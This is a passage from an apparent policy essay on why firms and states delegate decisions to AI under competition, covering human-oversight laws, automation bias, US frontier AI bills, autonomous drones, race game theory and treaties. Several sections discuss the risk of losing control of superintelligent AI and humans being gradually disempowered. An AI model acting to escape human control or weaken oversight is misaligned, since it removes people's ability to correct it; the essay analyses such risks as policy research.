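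Insurance can help with that last problem, provided the law makes companies buy enough of it. An insurer that expects to pay for an AI system's mistakes has a reason to inspect the system and charge more if nobody checks its decisions. The client then pays for part of the expected harm in advance, which gives it a reason to be careful. A flat premium gives it no such reason, because it pays the same however careless it is.

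Insurers may also refuse to cover AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some corporate policies. These risks are hard to pool because thousands of clients may rely on the same model, and one flaw could hit all of them at once. An exclusion leaves each client to bear its own losses, which encourages care, but it also makes compensation less likely for people the client harms.

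### Laws that require a person

A law can also require human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some public benefits.

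These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery and medical devices. The European Commission had argued that companies could not comply until the supporting technical standards were ready. It also presented the delay as part of a drive to make Europe more competitive.

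The Act should bind competitors fairly evenly once the duties apply. It covers foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output, and fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But its list of uses has gaps. For example, it includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not household claims, so the two insurers could both drop their reviewers without breaching Article 14. The EU's data protection law might still stop them, because it generally gives people a right to human intervention when a company makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone.

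### Do the reviewers review?

A firm can meet a requirement to employ reviewers even if they do little reviewing. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months after a computer program flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. The program was simpler than today's AI, but replacing it with a language model would not make the doctors spend longer on each claim.

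Reviewers who take their time can still accept a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists classified only about 45 percent correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

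In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that a reviewer's presence can make a faulty system look acceptable.

Some reviewers do better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused a tool for screening child neglect reports to show wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. These staff could see other information about the family and were free to disagree with the tool. A reviewer who sees only the AI system's conclusion and has a quota to meet has neither advantage.

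### Why better AI makes oversight dearer

Improvements in AI may make reviewers less attentive. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites Bastani and Cachon (2025), who show that as AI becomes more reliable, motivating people to oversee it effectively becomes prohibitively expensive.

Suppose a careful check catches three-quarters of an AI system's mistakes, and the company finds out that a reviewer skipped a check only when a mistake gets through. If the system gets 2 percent of claims wrong, skipping a check lets through an extra mistake 1.5 percent of the time. The penalty for each missed mistake then has to be about 67 times the value of the effort saved before checking is worthwhile for the reviewer. If the system gets 0.1 percent wrong, the penalty has to be about 1,333 times that value. Few companies could take that much from a reviewer over one claim. They would have to offer wages or bonuses large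 enough for the reviewer to have that much to lose.

A company could instead plant errors in the claims its reviewers check, as airports insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners watch. If 2 percent of the claims are such tests, the necessary penalty stays at about 67 or less however good the AI system becomes. But tests take up reviewers' time, and a company that gains little from careful review would not run them unless it had to. A law could require them and set a minimum pass rate. Unlike a requirement to employ reviewers, this would make it costly to employ inattentive ones.

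### Standards and large buyers

A technical standard is voluntary unless someone with power over the firm requires it. Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard require shops that accept their cards to follow a common data security standard, and a shop that ignores it risks penalties and eventually the loss of card payments. The standard binds shops without legislation because few can do without cards. An AI standard could bind firms in the same way if banks, insurers or app stores made it a condition of doing business.

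Courts can also give a standard force, because a firm that ignored a well-known standard will find it harder to persuade a judge that it took reasonable care. In the EU, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the AI Act. It can comply in another way, but must then prove that its way is good enough.

A certificate's scope matters as much as who demands it. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. An auditor can certify that an insurer has procedures for overseeing AI without finding out how many wrongly refused claims its reviewers catch. The chemical industry's certificates had the same weakness.

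Public procurement constrains suppliers most when its conditions cover their whole business. From 1965, US presidents barred most federal contractors from discriminating in employment, including against staff who never worked on a federal contract. A similar rule for AI would stop an insurer from having staff review only the government's claims while automating everyone else's. But the contractor rule rested on an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A company deciding whether to rebuild a review department would want to know that an AI rule would outlast the next election.

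### Who would supply the rule?

Legislators have their own reasons not to pass rules that restrain companies. The companies a rule would restrain are few, rich and well organised. Olson's account of why large groups fail to organise also applies to the people the rule would protect, since each has little at stake.

Companies can also sincerely want a common rule while pushing for a mild one that suits them. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent. Anthropic had earlier called for collective action when explaining its retreat from a promise to pause.

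US states add to the pressure by competing for data centres with exemptions from sales and property taxes. A state that ended its exemption alone would lose investment, but if all the states ended theirs together, they could keep the revenue. Faivre and Cen report, however, that Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, and that Ohio and Utah moved to limit their incentives or attach conditions to them.

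The same fear affected state laws on AI safety. California's governor vetoed the bill SB 1047 in 2024, after critics said its liability provisions would drive developers away. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less. SB 53, which California did enact, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. This gives the public and other governments useful information, but each developer still decides how strong most of its safeguards should be.

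A state with a large market can regulate with less fear of driving developers away, since they want to sell there. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in applying SB 53 to affect AI governance in other states and abroad. Federal officials spent much of 2025 trying to override state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, says the White House's attitude shifted markedly after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence.

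### The federal release framework

In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system.

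A framework like this can change a developer's choice, because a developer that refuses to cooperate may lose the right to sell its model. It is less clear whether the framework restrains all competitors equally. When the government acts against one company at a time, that company is at the same disadvantage as one that held back alone, and its rivals may gain customers while the restriction lasts. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework, so a developer that would gladly wait if its rivals had to wait cannot tell whether they do. The government could also relax the framework, or apply it selectively, without asking Congress.

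### Three bills for AI developers

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By early December there were three serious proposals on the most advanced models, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

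| Proposal | Who would test models | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Undergo evaluation, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Get approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meet government safety standards, including before internal use, and accept liability for unintended actions against third parties |

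All three would keep a careful developer from losing ground to a careless American rival, provided the regulator treated both developers alike. They differ in how much they would leave to the developers. Under FRONTIER, a company could still gain by doing less than its rivals, as long as its model stayed below the level of danger that would trigger government intervention. Under MONITOR, a company would no longer gain by releasing a model before approval, but it could still gain by developing one quickly and using it internally.

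The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting the regulator limit how fast developers' models improve. The regulator could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. This oversight power is the only part of the three proposals that directly addresses handing decisions to AI, and it applies to the organisations where doing so may be most tempting. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to come into force, which would give developers a reason to automate quickly. A developer might already have automated much of its research by then.

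Any of these laws would work only as well as its regulator could enforce it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes this point about a similar blueprint, which would require models to be approved by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. If the centre lacked the staff to keep pace with releases, it would either approve models without proper checks or hold them up. The paper suggests that the government could test models itself, since there are only about five leading US developers. It also stresses liability for severe harms, because without it firms would face few consequences for breaching their other duties.

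The bills' treatment of state law has changed. The draft that came before FRONTIER would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, so states could still demand more if the federal rule were weak. Developers would then have to follow several sets of rules, but so would their competitors.

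Foreign developers are harder to regulate. A US law can stop a Chinese company from selling a model to American customers, but if the company publishes the model's weights, people can download them anywhere. American developers will cite such models to argue that restraint at home only helps foreign rivals.

The bills also do not change the two insurers' situation, because they regulate the companies that build the most capable models, not the far larger number of firms that decide how much work and authority to give those models. A rule requiring insurers to keep a person checking claims would have to come from elsewhere, as it has in the states that now restrict how health insurers use AI.

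## What is different when the competitors are states?

A legislature can make every insurer in a country keep human reviewers, but nobody can pass a law that binds both the United States and China. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions, but either country can veto them, as can Russia, Britain and France. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and most treaties let them leave. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined.

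States that want a common rule therefore have to write it and punish cheats themselves, much as the seven firms in the layoff model would. Misplaced trust is also more dangerous for states, because one that holds back while its rivals cheat may lose a war, whereas a firm would lose profit.

### The security dilemma

Even states that want peace may arm against each other. The standard account, Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argues that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. If a country buys tanks because it fears invasion, its neighbour sees only more tanks across the border and buys its own. Both countries have then spent money without becoming safer.

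Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depended on two conditions. One is whether attacking is easier than defending. If it is, a state that waits may be beaten before it can respond, so it arms early and may strike first in a crisis. The other is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a country can build defences such as fortresses without alarming its neighbours. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier and states cannot tell the two kinds of weapon apart.

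Military AI does badly on the second condition, because the same software can steer a drone into a tank that has crossed the border or one still parked on the other side. As Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), AI is also harder to count than missiles. So two countries may disagree about which is ahead, and both might enter a war expecting to win.

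Whether AI favours attackers is less clear. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving that enemy unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts. In Ukraine, cheap drones have so far made it harder for either army to advance.

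### Why armies automate

Speed is the oldest reason to delegate to machines in war. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a crew may have only seconds to react.

In Ukraine the more immediate reason is jamming. Human pilots steer most drones there by radio, and each side jams the other's signals. *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Ali Dasdan's working paper on coordination failures, cites a 2026 report by the journalist Andrew Kramer that about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because of jamming or because the target is out of radio range. A drone that can steer itself over the last stretch doesn't need the signal. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At those rates,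 an army needs one or two drones to hit a target instead of five to ten.

Both armies also struggle to recruit soldiers. Ukraine's defence ministry says it is automating partly to reduce the risk to personnel and to make decisions faster. Dasdan suspects that casualties and recruitment problems add to the pressure to automate, but he calls this a conjecture because his sources name jamming and the technological race as the main causes.

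An army can keep a pilot in control of a drone despite jamming. Since 2024, Russia and Ukraine have both flown drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Autonomy is one of several solutions to jamming, and an army may choose it because it is cheaper or more flexible.

The table sets out how far automation had gone, according to the reports that Dasdan cites.

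| Task | What drones could do | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Flying to the target area | Complete some missions without a link to the operator (Ukrainian defence ministry, 2026) | Set the mission |
| The final approach | Pursue and strike a target once locked on, in some Ukrainian models (late 2025) | Choose the target |
| Recognising targets | Experimental systems on both sides (2026) | Make the final decision, under Ukraine's stated policy |
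| Finding, ranking and pursuing several kinds of target with no human action | Nothing in use by the end of 2025 | All of it |

Ukraine's policy keeps the final decision with people, but they now make it earlier. A pilot who picks a target and then loses the signal cannot call off the attack if a civilian walks into view. As drones lock on from farther away, pilots know less about what the drones will hit, even if the policy never changes. Further automation seems likely. In March 2026 Ukraine opened its battlefield data to partners who train AI models, and its defence minister has said that "we must outperform Russia in every technological cycle".

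Each army in this war gains by automating, whether or not the other does, so automation looks like a dominant strategy. But they are not necessarily in a trap, because joint restraint might not benefit both. A ban on self-guiding drones would help whichever side had more soldiers or better jammers, and Dasdan does not claim that both would want one. Civilians near the front have the clearest interest in a limit, but they have no part in the choice.

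### Trap or assurance game?

Theorists have studied the race to build the most powerful AI more closely than the race to delegate to it. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that can each speed up by paying less attention to risk. It concludes that countries will tend to race when the gain from being first exceeds the perceived risk of haste, and that cooperation is more stable otherwise. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends the analysis to dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and proliferation, and suggests that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

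*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for when one game turns into another. In the game, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, or to pause. If a racing state builds superintelligence first, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of it, which harms both states equally. A pausing state takes every precaution and is slower, but it may still finish first, and then it does so safely.

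Let a safe win be worth 1, and let the loser get nothing. Suppose the two states are equally capable, so each has an even chance if both make the same choice. With a moderate value for technological uncertainty (0.2 in the model), a state that races alone raises its chance of winning to about 68 percent. Its expected payoff is then

0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

where *C* is the harm from losing control, measured against the value of a safe win. The table gives one state's payoff for three values of *C*.

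| The state | Its rival | *C* = 0.5 | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Races | Races | 0.35 | 0.28 | −0.03 |

The states' incentives depend on *C*, which is how bad losing control would be relative to how good winning would be. If *C* is below about 0.76, as when losing control is half as bad as winning is good, the states are in a trap. If *C* is between about 0.76 and 2.16, as when losing control is equally bad, they are in an assurance game, and each will pause if it trusts the other to. If *C* is higher, as when losing control is three times as bad, each does best to pause even if the other races. A leader's opinion of how bad a disaster would be can therefore determine which game the country is in.

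When one state is ahead, reassurance may not be enough to make both pause. Suppose the leader would win 80 percent of the time if both made the same choice, and *C* is 1. The leader then does best to pause whatever its rival does. But the trailing state can raise its chance of winning from 20 to about 35 percent by racing, which is worth the risk to it. It already knows that the leader will pause, so it needs some other reason to hold back, such as a share of the benefits or a penalty.

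The numbers depend on assumptions that favour agreement. The model assumes that both states know *C* and agree on it, and that pausing removes all risk of disaster. It also assumes that somebody still wins after a pause, so it describes a careful race better than a ban. Roussel and colleagues concede that states make a sequence of choices rather than a single one, and that politicians facing elections may not pursue their country's long-term interest.

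They also argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing open letters, opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Polls and institutes are weak evidence about what leaders would give up. Rendall and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with this one, quote President Donald Trump's declaration, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could start the race it fears by speeding up to stay ahead.

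### Could the winner lose too?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a country that races to superintelligence may defeat its own purpose. They accept the usual assumptions in favor of racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and want above all to survive. In their view, these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

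If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The state running the project could avoid this risk only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or expected to win themselves. But the argument for racing assumes that rivals understand the stakes, a project that size is hard to hide, and if a rival expects to win, the race is probably close.

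A country racing for a decisive advantage would also have to keep control of its own AI system. Such an advantage requires the system's abilities to grow too fast for other countries to catch up, and control is likely to be hardest when abilities grow that fast. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so a democratic country that won the race might stop being a democracy.

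Because of these dangers, Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

Many people who favour racing reply that a state cannot safely trust its rivals at all. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay that disputes this view, quotes a typical statement of it: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer argues more generally that states can never be sure of each other's intentions, which may change with a new leader, so each seeks as much power as it can get.

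The payoffs can express this disagreement. Suppose that holding back alone leads to permanent domination by the rival, and that this is worth −50 instead of 0. A state would then need to be about 86 percent sure that its rival would hold back before it did so itself. This is still an assurance game, but few governments are that sure of an adversary. Katzke and Futerman assume that states regard being at an enemy's mercy as a worst case, which fits poorly with the lower threshold implied by a payoff of 0. They could answer that a race is nearly as bad, since it may end in war or with nobody in control. The disagreement depends on how much worse it is to hold back alone than to race.

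Racing can be rational for a state. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not build it, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 percent would reverse that decision, and this standard is much easier to meet than eliminating all risk of cheating.

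Rendall and colleagues question how likely a preventive attack is. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over research that appears harmless. But they add that either country might take that risk if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively.

The argument that racing is self-defeating also covers only part of the competition between states, because most delegation to AI is gradual. Katzke and Futerman accept that if the benefits of AI come gradually, as a country adopts it across its economy and army, rivals can keep pace and nobody gains a decisive advantage. Rivals would then have no reason to attack, but each government would still have strong reason to automate its logistics, intelligence and drones a little faster than the others.

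### What makes agreements hold

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, had many of the features that help an agreement last. It had only two parties, each gained from the other's promise to deploy no more than 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads, and each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Even so, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

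States often refuse inspections because an inspector who can confirm compliance may also learn how to attack them. Katzke and Futerman take this point from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who consider it the main reason arms control is rare. Suppose an army wanted to prove that its drones cannot attack without a person's approval. It would have to show its rival the software, which would help the rival jam or deceive the drones. The proof would also be worth little, because an update could remove the approval step the next day.

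Large training projects are easier to monitor, because they need specialised chips and data centres that satellites can see. Katzke and Futerman propose adding whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips. They think a superintelligence project would stand out from civilian AI. This claim is less convincing when companies train commercial models in the world's largest data centres, because a secret military project might look the same from above. An agreement could instead limit every very large training run, but each country would then have to give up much more.

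An agreement on the most powerful models might need only the United States and China at first, since few other countries could build them. An agreement on autonomous drones would need dozens of countries, and armed groups would remain outside it.

An agreement also has to benefit each party. A freeze on AI development preserves the leader's advantage, so the country that is behind will want something in return. Even an agreement that benefits both governments may do little to prevent the loss of public influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. For example, two governments could promise never to use autonomous weapons against each other while continuing to automate their police and tax offices.

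Finally, a treaty can penalize countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals between members and non-members. A country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and export markets. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

### A tariff on outsiders

The economist William Nordhaus (2015) applied this idea to global warming in *Climate Clubs*. Club members would each keep a carbon price above an agreed minimum and charge a small tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, only agreements that cut emissions very little were stable without a tariff. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few percent was enough for a large and stable club. At $100 a ton, even a 10 percent tariff could not keep every region in.

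Suppose meeting the club's rules would cost a country a net $10 billion a year, and it sells $500 billion of goods a year to members. If its exporters had to absorb the whole tariff, a 1 percent tariff would cost them $5 billion a year and the country would stay out, but a 3 percent tariff would cost them $15 billion and the country would do better to join. The members would have good reason to impose the tariff, because in Nordhaus's model a small tariff benefits them.

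The tariff applies to all of a non-member's goods, not just to the carbon emitted in making them. A charge on carbon alone would be too small to change a government's mind, because most emissions come from things that countries do not export, such as household electricity. Much delegation to AI likewise takes place in services and government offices that sell nothing abroad. With a general tariff, customs officials would also not need to find out which decisions a foreign factory had left to an AI system.

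Two proposals apply similar penalties to AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) suggests that an international body certify countries whose AI regulation meets a common standard. Members would refuse goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell those countries specialised chips. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies similarly use their control of the chip supply chain. Members would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits, and prevent outsiders from undercutting them.

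A penalty gives a country a reason to hold back only if holding back would end the penalty. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the restrictions don't depend on how carefully China develops AI, so they give China no reason to be more careful. They also encourage China to make its own chips, which would weaken any later offer of chips in return for joining a club.

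A club's members might also struggle to penalise the country that matters most. If the United States stayed out, the others would have to penalise their largest supplier of AI and, in many cases, their main military ally. Even a tariff that outweighs $10 billion a year will not outweigh the fear of losing a war. A club therefore seems better suited to civilian delegation, where countries mainly fear losing exports, than to weapons.

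### Is AI harder to control than earlier weapons?

Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions, and judges that most of them make agreement on AI harder. AI is valuable to both armies and businesses, its civilian and military uses are hard to separate, and software is hard to inspect. Leading in AI also brings prestige rather than the disgrace that comes with using poison gas.

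These judgements come from one author's preliminary working paper, written with AI assistance, and he describes them as qualitative. Several of the dimensions overlap, so adding up the unfavourable entries would exaggerate the difference. AI's commercial value, for example, counts against it under strategic value, under the convergence of military and economic motives, and under dual use.

The comparison is also between specific weapons and a whole technology. States banned nerve gas without banning chemistry. A fairer comparison would be with particular uses of AI, such as launching nuclear weapons or hunting people with drones, some of which already carry a stigma. Dasdan also counts biological weapons among the cases of substantial coordination, although the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after joining the ban. His most persuasive point is that countries would lose much of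 AI's economic value by limiting it in general, whereas limiting warheads involved no such loss.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Their review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of experts will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

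Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts a majority of states as supporters, but JURIST describes the 98 as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes the last night of bargaining from a pro-treaty standpoint. At about 2 a.m. the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by 3.30. When a decision requires consensus, the state that least wants a limit can determine how strong that limit is.

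The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Three days after the conference, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric argued to the Security Council that no weapon or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control.

Løvold thinks states that want a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere. Willing states have done this before, with treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. Such a treaty can stigmatize a weapon and may influence countries that have not signed. But it does not protect its members from a rival outside it, and the five countries that gave notice of leaving the mine treaty in 2025 decided that this lack of protection mattered more than the treaty's benefits.

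### Nuclear pledges and declarations on AI

States have come closer to agreement on nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep people in control of any decision to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle for the United States and China. Russia had not made a similar commitment by the end of that year.

A country with secure nuclear forces loses little by making the pledge, and it has good reason to fear that a faulty system might start a war. A weaker country loses more if it expects an enemy's first strike to kill its leaders. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automation. By most accounts, that system still left the final order to a few officers in a bunker. No country can check from outside whether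 another has kept such people in place, or whether they would do more than approve a computer's advice.

Declarations on AI in general have been broader and weaker. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Signing therefore committed them to little, and the United States, China, Google and Meta face no penalty for not signing. Shared warnings could still be useful, because a country can learn from a rival's accident without giving up any of its own AI.

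Two weeks later, Al Jazeera reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a global framework on AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. He can convene governments and publicise their refusals, but he cannot tax or fine them. The experts on autonomous weapons have until the end of 2028 to produce a text on those weapons alone.

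## To whom should a recommendation be addressed?

António Guterres addressed his call for a global framework on AI to governments, which have the power to create one. Many other recommendations about AI are addressed to an actor that would fall behind its competitors if it followed them. A writer makes this addressee error by explaining that competition is pushing firms or states to delegate, then asking only one of them to stop. The consumer group that urged a single insurer to bring back its reviewers made this error, because its request left the rival free to take that insurer's customers.

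Asking a competitor to hold back can make sense if careful review pays for itself, or if the firms are in an assurance game and need only reassurance that the others will hold back too. It is a mistake when the writer's own diagnosis has ruled out both possibilities, because a firm that really is forced by its rivals to delegate will not comply for long, and if it can comply, the writer has overstated the pressure.

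### Remedies with nobody to carry them out

In the last part of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies. They do not make the mistake of asking any single firm or country to hold back, but they seldom say who should act. One column of the table lists some of their proposals, and the other two are inferences from how each proposal would work.

| Proposal | Who could carry it out | Would it work if only one actor did it? |
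|---|---|---|
| Track the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes | Statistical agencies, researchers | Yes, as a source of information |
| Require human oversight of critical decisions | Legislatures | Only among firms under the same law |
| Tax AI revenue and subsidise human participation | Legislatures | Partly, though activity may move abroad |
| Build norms against AI that is too autonomous | Nobody in particular | Probably not |
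| Develop AI delegates that argue for people's interests | AI developers, researchers | Perhaps, if people find them useful |
| Improve tools for forecasting and bargaining | Researchers and their funders | Yes |

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the rules, taxes and norms are weak. Each sacrifices some of the value that AI could produce, and the more it sacrifices, the more firms gain by getting around it. The measures would also be "much less effective" without wide adoption. If only some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI, the strongest economies might end up in the countries whose people had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

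The proposal for AI delegates is unusual because it does not require anyone to fall behind. A capable AI advocate might help a person whether or not others had one. But the proposal would mean handing still more work to AI, so it is better suited to people who worry about losing influence than to people who worry about delegation itself.

### The letter that asked every laboratory to pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) comes closer to the error. This open letter asked developers for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Its signatories described AI laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race". They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If that could not happen quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

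These conditions show that the signatories understood the problem. But the letter did not specify who would check that laboratories had stopped, what would happen if one refused, or which governments should step in. An executive who agreed with the letter could still wait for other laboratories to stop first. Only governments could have forced all the laboratories to stop, and the letter's request that they impose a moratorium was one sentence long.

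A year later, Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024), for the Future of Life Institute, that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He concluded that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside" and called on lawmakers to act. In September 2025 the institute published a shorter statement, with more than 134,000 signatures, that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. No company can impose a prohibition on its rivals, so the request was now addressed to those who could bind the companies rather than to the companies themselves.

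Advice to businesses often appeals to duty and reputation. Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI's New Role in Prior Authorizations* advises health insurance executives to have a clinician make each decision and answer for it by name, and to "do the right thing and be vocal about what you're doing". This is reasonable advice for an insurer whose customers notice and reward such conduct. But anyone who also claims that rivals are forcing insurers to automate is addressing the advice to the wrong party.

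### Why advice goes to the players

Behavioural scientists have debated a similar mistake in their own field. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) distinguish individual ("i-frame") policies, which help people do better under existing rules, from system ("s-frame") policies, which change the rules. Both researchers had spent years designing ways to help people save more, eat better and use less energy, and they came to believe that this had been the wrong priority.

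One reason was that the results were small. Two American "nudge units", teams that test minor changes such as reworded letters, ran 126 trials on 23 million people. On average, the changes increased the intended behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in published academic studies.

Pensions show how this can happen when competition is part of the cause. Until the 1980s, many American employers paid retired workers a predictable pension. Some then found it cheaper to have workers save for themselves, and Chater and Loewenstein write that competitive pressure forced other employers to follow. Researchers responded by looking for better ways to persuade workers to save. Australia instead required employers to contribute substantially to every worker's retirement fund, so no employer could undercut the rest by paying nothing.

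Whether a policy changes the rules depends on whose choices we consider. A ban on displaying cigarettes only nudges smokers, who can still buy them, but it binds every shopkeeper. Similarly, asking an insurer to keep its reviewers only advises that one company, while a law requiring reviewers changes the rules for all insurers.

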